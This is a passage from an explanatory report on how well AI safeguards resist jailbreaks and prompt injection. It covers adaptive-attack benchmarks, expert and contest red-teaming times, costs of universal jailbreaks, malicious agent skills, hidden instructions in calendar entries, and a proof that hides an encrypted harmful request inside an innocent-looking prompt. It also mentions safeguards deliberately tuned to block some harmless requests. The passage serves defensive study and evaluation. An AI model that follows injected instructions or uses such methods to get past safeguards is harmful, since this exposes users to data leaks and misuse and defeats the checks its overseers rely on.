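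Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the agent and the defences, and used only 100 test cases and two small models. Some of the increase also came from a stronger attack rather than a failing defence. The original attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent, so the new ones might have succeeded much more often against it too.

Attackers don't need that much access to learn from their failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had three models attack one another and themselves in 21 invented scenarios. In one scenario the defending model had to keep an earlier user's password secret, and in another it had to judge a conference paper by its reviewers' scores. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started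 each round with no memory of earlier ones. Each pairing of attacker and defender fought five times per scenario, for 945 battles in all.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The figures show how often attackers had beaten each defending model by that round. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the battles stopped after 15 rounds, so the results don't show whether or where it would level off.

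An attacker is more likely to succeed with 15 attempts than with one, even if it learns nothing between them. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same 15 attempts but hid the earlier attempts and replies from them. These attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but even without the two doubtful wins, a gap of 11 to zero would be hard to attribute to chance.

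Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed them unchanged, in effect as a fixed test. The series worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on and in 12% against the other two models. A tester who reuses attacks collected on one model can therefore get a reassuring score on another, even if that second model is vulnerable to other attacks. A third of the replays failed even against the original model, so running each saved attack once would miss some that can work.

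### How much does it cost to break a defence?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they are testing whether each defence works at all and leave aside how hard it is to break. Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Otherwise a defence might look strong only because the tester gave up early. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which fails after 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips isn't secure in the way cryptography is. The assumption also makes sense for jailbreaks because one well-equipped attacker can find a technique and publish it for everyone else.

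But a regulator who wants to set a minimum cost to break can't estimate that cost from how often attackers with ample resources succeed. The attackers in these experiments had advantages that many real attackers lack. For the reinforcement learning attacks, the researchers used a private model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. When they searched for prompts that would get past filters, they could see each filter's confidence score. A company running a real service could hide that score and suspend accounts that keep sending attacks.

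Some of the attacks still needed few queries. In the AgentDojo experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect.

The human success rate also depends on how it is counted. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Single submissions often had little chance of success, and fewer than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. A defence may therefore stop nearly every individual attacker even if a group of hundreds eventually breaks it.

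*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker, which had no access to the model's internals, didn't know which defence it faced, and learned only how often each injection worked. A commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the injections and had six tries at each target. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Against the Protect AI filter, the success rate rose from 7.2% for static attacks to 15.4% for adaptive ones.

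Those rates are far below the 71% and 90% that Nasr and colleagues got against the same two filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the attacker's budget can't account for the whole gap. The choice of model made a large difference in Ma and colleagues' own tests, where PIGuard let through only 4.6% on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. Even so, their results show that an attacker who is neither rich nor well-informed can expose these weaknesses.

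The success of adaptive attacks also depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, they got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out exactly what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document said, such as a to-do list. In the vaguer tasks, an injection can look like ordinary content, which makes it hard to detect with a filter that searches for commands. A test made up mostly of precise requests would overstate how safe the agent is for people who delegate more.

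Researchers don't yet agree on a unit for the attacker's effort. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduces a software toolbox that records queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness relative to how much computation the attacker uses. When an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each failure, the rewriting adds about 2NL operations per attempt, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the attacking model and L is the number of tokens it handles.

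With invented but plausible figures, a model with 8 billion parameters would need 16 trillion operations for a rewrite of 1,000 tokens. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would take 0.16 seconds for each rewrite, or under three minutes for a thousand. Running the target and judging its replies add to the total, but the attacker's own computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Account bans, limits on attempts and the need for expertise could be much greater obstacles.

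### Protection that partly survived

Some defences restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because injections would have failed by design in most of their test cases. Ma and colleagues included four defences that restrict actions. Adaptive attacks against three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, succeeded at most 11% of the time in each category of task. Ma and colleagues rated the fourth, CaMeL, the most effective defence overall.

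This protection made the agents less useful. With DRIFT, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. CaMeL reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points, but some of the researchers who ran this test also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

Another approach is to give the defender a memory of the conversation. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 57.4% of battles without this memory and 31.5% with it. An attacker can erase the memory by opening a new session, so providers have reason to look for patterns across sessions.

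In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026), Sabolić, Basani and colleagues examined classifiers that judge groups of similar queries together. Judging queries in groups rather than separately reduced the success rates of two leading automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. When the researchers adapted attacks to the defence, success rates rose to as high as 100%. Both original attacks already adjusted after failed attempts, so a test can include an attacker who adapts to each reply and still miss one who adapts to the safeguard's design. The researchers still consider judging queries in groups promising.

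SkillSonar, a guard presented in *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), kept more of its protection. It was built for agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A malicious skill can lead an agent to leak passwords or change files while it appears to help with the user's task. SkillSonar is itself a skill that has the agent check whether each sensitive action fits the user's task, and then go ahead, find a safer way or ask for confirmation.

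The guard SkillSonar prevented about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in a fixed test, but only about half when the attacker could adapt. In the fixed test, run against the model GLM-5, it reduced attack success from 48.2% to 10.4% for kinds of attack that its developers had used to improve it, and from 60.6% to 11.5% for kinds they had held back. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise its malicious skills over three rounds against the finished guard. The attacker succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% when it had the same number of rounds against an agent without the guard.

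The remaining protection was uneven. Attack success fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for skills that misrepresented what they did. GLM-5 did about as well on harmless tasks with the guard as without it, so the guard wasn't simply refusing everything. However, the attacker had only three rounds, and a more persistent one might do better. The guard also stayed the same while the attacker learned, unlike safeguards that developers keep updating.

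### What a pass certifies

Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results cover 32 combinations of model and defence, including models with no added defence. Attacks in the static test had a 0% success rate against twelve of these, but adaptive search had success rates of 47% to 89% against the same twelve. A regulator who required a static score of 0% would have passed all twelve, including GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and could not have told the strongest from the weakest by that score.

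A static test is still useful for narrower purposes. It can reveal a working attack or show that this version of a system blocks the particular attacks tested. Blocking known attacks matters because some attackers only copy what they find online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against such unsophisticated attackers. A developer can also rerun the test after each update to check whether old attacks work again. But the score can't be used to guarantee how often new attacks will succeed, and it is a poor basis for comparing safeguards.

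An adaptive test gives better evidence than a fixed one, but its result depends on which model attacks and for how many rounds. Under a rule that allows an attack success rate of at most 5% in Jain and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would pass a five-round test and Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail. All three would fail a ten-round test. Over 15 rounds, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2.9% of battles when GPT-5.4 was the attacker and in 14.3% when another copy of Opus 4.6 was, so it would pass only against GPT-5.4.

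A developer who reports that a safeguard passed a test should state who the attackers were, when they tested it, how many attempts they had and what feedback they saw. Even when a thorough test fails to break a defence, it doesn't prove that nobody will, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Deployed products change often and combine several safeguards, so a result for one defence on one model may not apply to them.

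An adaptive test can become harder when repeated with a newer attacking model, even if the pass mark stays the same. Ma and colleagues expect their attack to become more effective as the model that writes the injections improves. A system that passed against Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore fail against a later model without having changed.

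## Are deployed models getting harder to jailbreak?

Since 2024, some deployed models have become much harder to jailbreak, mainly in the few areas where developers have worked hardest, such as biological weapons. Other models can still be jailbroken with techniques that anyone can find online.

Testers measure resistance to jailbreaks in different ways, and the same model can do well by one measure and badly by another. Some count the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the money an automated search costs. Others measure the share of attempts that succeed, or record only whether anyone succeeded.

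### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. In May 2024 it reported that four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers tried basic attacks five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long experts took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

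Two systems are weak evidence of a trend. AISI doesn't name them or say that one company made both, so differences between developers may explain part of the fortyfold difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. The type of request mattered even more, as biological requests could take about five hours when other harmful requests took about ten minutes.

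Two later results appear in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks the model carries out over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

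Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes interim findings from AISI, which was still testing the model when it came out in June.

| System | Requests | Expert time | What the jailbreak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | Universal, including multi-step tasks |
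| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | About 2 more days | Some steps of longer tasks, unreliably |

These times can't be read as a single trend. AISI warned that its Fable 5 times don't measure the model's relative robustness and can't be compared directly with its other tests, because the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. Hacking is also harder to police than biological misuse, because security staff have legitimate reasons to make many of the same requests as attackers. The six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore don't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result.

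Attackers were also improving. In February 2026, AISI announced a stronger automated attack that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an hour of expert work now achieves more than it did in 2025, safeguards have to improve just to keep the time needed to break them constant.

Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers failed within hours if answers to single questions count as a break, but after about two days AISI still couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task.

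AISI also depends on developers for early access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The public record therefore lacks AISI pre-release results for one of the year's most capable models, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.

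### Long searches without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers developed a universal jailbreak that got past the company's earlier safeguards. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards instead of just patching that one attack.

The two-stage classifier system that Anthropic presented in January 2026 held up better. Testers spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break it, according to the United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. Nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested. CNAS points out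 that testers did find narrower jailbreaks.

If testers found universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 580 hours on average. But the value of an hour of testing depends on how testers spend it. These testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably small variations on others. A specialist who spends a week building on each partial success may get further than a crowd that spends the same number of hours on separate guesses. Anthropic also ran this test on its own system.

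Tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards show how much results can depend on the testers and tasks. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that organises jailbreaking contests, offered the public rewards for breaking similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. By June 5, contestants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. AISI's team, however, found a jailbreak for single questions within hours.

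Contestants had to get the model through a complete hacking task, which is harder than getting it to answer a single question. They also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its reasons for caution.

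Outside firms had mixed results, mostly on the same Opus 4.8 variant. Trajectory Labs found a way to make it exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt the method to the final safeguards. The firm then spent about five more days on AISI's February technique without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs tried established techniques on one task for about 20 hours and failed.

Anthropic's best evidence of improvement between releases comes from an automated attacker built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards. The attacker tried to get each model to complete a set of short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns per run and could go back and try again when it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

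Because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same, the drop reflects a change in the products. It is weaker evidence of how well they resist attackers who have since improved. Anthropic also built both the attacker and the safeguards. Some of the improvement came with false positives, because Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests.

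Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on a similar automated search for universal jailbreaks, which is like running one A100 chip for 80 years. It planned to continue the search after release. The figure measures OpenAI's effort, but a regulator would also need to know what the search found and how well the fixes worked.

### The price of a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) directly compares several companies' products. It reports tests done in the summer of 2026 for FAR.AI, an outside nonprofit research organisation in California. The team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500.

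The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models at more than $14,000, if one exists.

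| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on the size of the search. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the lower bound on cost. The real gap between the strongest and weakest models could therefore be much larger than the table shows.

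Newer releases were not always safer. Ten of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Even the improvement in biology is uncertain, because Timm and colleagues used automated graders that missed 33% of the real biology jailbreaks when checked against human judgements. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, which is below the 75% bar. The ten successes on Grok 4.3 show that the misses weren't spread that evenly, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the responses that weren't jailbreaks.

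Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much to run on this scale. That may help explain why their test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found one in six hours. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, so AISI's jailbreak may have stopped working. But AISI's experts could also change their approach after each failure, whereas FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same whatever the model replied. FAR.AI uses the test to support a proposed minimum standard, but says that passing it doesn't make a model secure.

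### Breaks per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates how often a single attempt gets forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons. As of early December 2026, its latest such estimates cover three models released or tested in November.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

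Gray Swan also held a public contest from November 16 to 27. The 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of their attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the contestants broke a model at least once. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with a 0.3% success rate for attempts against it, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with a rate of 11.4%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 6 attempts on Nemotron and 230 on Terra. At the pace of Anthropic's public contest, roughly 100 attempts an hour, 230 attempts would take a little over two hours. A persistent attacker may therefore get a forbidden answer within hours, even from a model with a very low success rate per attempt. That answer might be of little use by itself, since these rates count single breaks, not universal jailbreaks.

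Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and contestants don't know which model they are attacking. But the company works with some of the developers it rates, including Anthropic. Each contest also brings in different people with new attacks, so a lower attack success rate in the next contest wouldn't by itself show that models had improved.

### Covert tests by US government auditors

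In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, tested the four most used AI services, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators asked each service for help planning a physical attack. Their requests triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, removed text or suspended accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards every time with common techniques, and each service produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO confirmed through its own research and interviews with experts that the information was usable.

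These tests covered parts of the product that most others leave out, such as account suspensions, whereas Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through the programming interfaces that software developers use. But GAO ran only one test on each service, divided the services between two kinds of attack, and didn't disclose which service gave which result, so nobody can use its findings to rank the four services or tell whether any had improved. The 12 hours is the time it took to produce a whole plan, and GAO notes that this could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

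GAO's results are compatible with the strong results of Claude and GPT models in FAR.AI's July test. GAO tested in spring, before Anthropic released Fable 5, and its investigators could respond to each refusal. Neither of GAO's scenarios concerned biological weapons or hacking, which Timm and colleagues say are the two areas where developers have put the most work into safeguards.

### Why resistance doesn't rise steadily

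AISI found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. Scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public contest. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into building and testing safeguards, and to which models they choose to protect. Resistance can therefore fall from one release to the next if a developer protects the new model less thoroughly, however capable it is.

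How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the kind of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested 7,826 harmful requests and found that disguising them by fixed rules almost never worked. But the strongest adaptive search succeeded on at least 11% of requests to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1's safety results were mixed. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. But Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak it would rate as critical, and the new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

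Anthropic had also changed what the safeguards were supposed to block. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 counted as a break partly because it got the model to help find security flaws, but Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for such flaws. A tester who repeated the old requests on Fable 5.1 would have to drop some of them or record permitted answers as failures.

People sometimes disagree about whether a model has been jailbroken. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Within days, the US government acted on another disputed report about the same model.

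Public safety may depend more on the least protected capable model than on the average one. Timm and colleagues warn that someone who fails with one company's model can try another's, so strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI offer limited protection while a rival's flagship model costs $58 to break. Models that anyone can download add to the problem, because users can cheaply remove their trained refusals and developers can't patch copies already in circulation. AISI still sees value in protecting the most capable models well because this delays when dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread, though the delay lasts only until a poorly protected model catches up.

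## Could any safeguard be built that never needs revising?

A safeguard that works by recognising harmful text will probably always need revising, although the mathematical proofs on this question are weaker than their summaries suggest. A limit on what a system can do may last much longer. For example, it can stop an AI agent from sending money to a stranger, however an attacker words the instruction. But it does little to stop a user from getting dangerous information, because the harm is in the answer itself.

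Wolf and colleagues' theorem on prompt length was about a model with no outside protection, but the proofs below are about filters and other safeguards placed around a model.

### Can a filter be perfect?

Vassilev (2025), who works at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that any fixed set of safeguards will let some harmful prompts through. The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument concerns a "checker", a program that confirms a statement when it finds a valid proof, and assumes that prompts can be any length.

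1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs this prompt". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
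4. That program would be short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about 20 bits to write if n is a million.
5. A program shorter than n bits would therefore output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt.

The proof establishes less than Vassilev concludes from it. The checker fails to confirm a statement about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a filter only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. A filter that blocks everything catches every forbidden prompt without confirming any such statement. The program in step 3 also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so the proof assumes there is already some way to list them. Vassilev's second version, for models with finite context windows, includes a case where the statement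 is false for every forbidden prompt, and a checker that doesn't confirm a false statement is working correctly.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on code that would do something harmful when run. A program might run a calculation first and do the harmful thing only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell for every calculation whether it will end.

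For a policy like the ban on harmful code, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, its developer could add a list of exceptions and get an exact filter, which is impossible. So no finite series of patches can make a filter exact. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

These results assume the model can produce any text, of any length. A real model has a maximum output length and therefore a finite number of possible outputs, so an exact filter exists in principle as an enormous list with a verdict for each output. However, no general method can produce that list from the length limit alone. Amer and colleagues also prove a result about messages that lead their reader to do harm, but it applies to an idealised reader who carries out any program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They state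 that it isn't a theorem about persuading people.

Testing has a similar limit. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that any automatic rule for deciding when to stop testing will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

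In one kind of puzzle, the solver squares a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the solver starts with 2 and divides by 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Each step needs the result of the step before, so extra computers don't help. But the person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can use these factors to find a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴, which is 16. A real puzzle uses far more squarings and a number too large for anyone else to factor.

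The proof combines such a puzzle with encryption:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Without the key, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits.
3. A program that writes innocent prompts chooses its words partly at random. The attacker runs such a program with these digits in place of its random choices, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
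4. The model works out the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.
5. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that the puzzle has no unknown shortcut, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the digits, and that the filter can't examine the model's internals. It also needs a model that carries out step 4, so Ball and colleagues constructed one, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They have therefore proved that a weaker filter can't protect some possible models, but they haven't shown that any model on sale is one of them. They warn against dismissing the result for that reason, because in 2016 a seemingly contrived weakness in Ethereum, a blockchain platform, led to the theft of over $60 million.

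An operator could make this theorem inapplicable by giving the filter as much computing time as the model, but the filter would cost more to run. Ball and colleagues prove two further theorems in which even a much more powerful filter fails, but these apply only to a model that holds a secret key and effectively cooperates with attackers. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. It applies when the harm is hard for anyone to see in the text, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients.

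A filter's strength depends partly on the model behind it. If an operator installs a more capable model but keeps the old filter, the difference in computing power between the two grows.

### Is there ever a last repair?

Developers can also keep repairing a safeguard. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated repairs eventually give complete protection. Their first proposition has three conditions: the set of attacks is finite, an attack that has stopped working never works again, and developers repair the safeguard against each attack by some finite date. If all three hold, there is a last repair, after which none of the attacks works.

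Suppose there are only five attacks, and the developer repairs them on days 3, 4, 10, 12 and 31. The system is fully protected from day 31 on. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of attacks, because a finite list of repair dates always has a latest one. But if an update on day 20 undoes the repair from day 3, the second condition fails, and the repair on day 31 no longer guarantees full protection.

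Suppose the list of attacks never ends and the developer blocks one a day, in order. Every attack eventually stops working. Attack 1,000, for example, fails from day 1,000 onward. But on that day attack 1,001 still works, and the next day attack 1,002 does. An attacker who always uses the next attack on the list succeeds every day, even though the developer never falls behind schedule.

Even if the list of attacks is finite, repairing them all may take many rounds of testing. If each round picks one of five attacks at random, including ones already repaired, the developer needs 11.4 rounds on average to find them all. With 5,000 attacks, the average is about 45,000 rounds. If the 5,000 attacks fall into five equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average is again 11.4 rounds. Repairs that block a whole technique can therefore save far more testing than repairs that block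 a single wording.

The number of real prompts is finite because each one has to fit in a context window. If a model uses 100,000 different tokens and accepts a million at a time, the number of possible prompts has about five million digits. Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt a modern window can hold, so for a general chatbot the list is endless in practice.

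The other two conditions are also doubtful in practice. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken protection a model already had, and that longer context windows and new tools allow new attacks. A very narrow system could meet all three conditions. If a ticket machine accepts only 50 menu choices, its operator can test all 50 and rerun the tests after every update.

### What an imperfect safeguard can still do

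None of these proofs shows that real systems are easy to attack. In Ball and colleagues' proof, harmful prompts are easy to make, but only for a model built to follow them. Vassilev notes that the incompleteness argument gives attackers no method for writing a working prompt, and recommends updating safeguards because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones.

A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful despite these proofs, because even an infinite number of mistakes can be a tiny share of what happens in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. However, attackers look for the mistakes, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a low loss. They estimate the minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that are attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the least damage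 a successful attack does. With invented figures, if one use in 10,000 is an attack, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $10 million, the expected loss is at least $20 per use. A safeguard that cut the success rate to 0.2% would reduce that minimum to $2.

An imperfect safeguard may also persuade attackers to give up. In the second part of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan treat security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into searching. The attacker gives up when

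m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws before anyone exploits them, and μ is the rate at which the defender repairs them afterwards. For the attacker, v is the value of each unit of time inside the system, r is how productive the search is, and c is the cost of each unit of effort.

In the paper's illustrative example, v is 4 and the other four quantities are 1. The left-hand side is then 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so the attacker searches and breaks in 50% of the time. If the defender doubles both m and μ, the left-hand side becomes 4 and the attacker gives up, even though the system still has flaws.

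If better tools then halve the attacker's costs, the right-hand side rises to 8. The attacker starts searching again and breaks in about 29% of the time, although the defender has changed nothing. To keep deterring attackers, protection therefore has to rise as attacks get cheaper. The model also assumes that attackers weigh costs against gains and do their own searching. Someone who copies a published jailbreak spends almost nothing, so this deterrence would have little effect on them.

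### Limiting what the system can do

A safeguard might last longer if it didn't have to recognise attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting an agent once it has read untrusted text, so that the text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The model may still be fooled, but the restrictions limit what it can do as a result.

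In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan to read today's entries and email them to the boss's address. An instruction that an attacker has hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it could still change what the email says.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, develops this idea further. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes how the original works:

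1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools, such as email or a calendar.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a second, quarantined model reads the document and extracts it. This model can't operate any tools.
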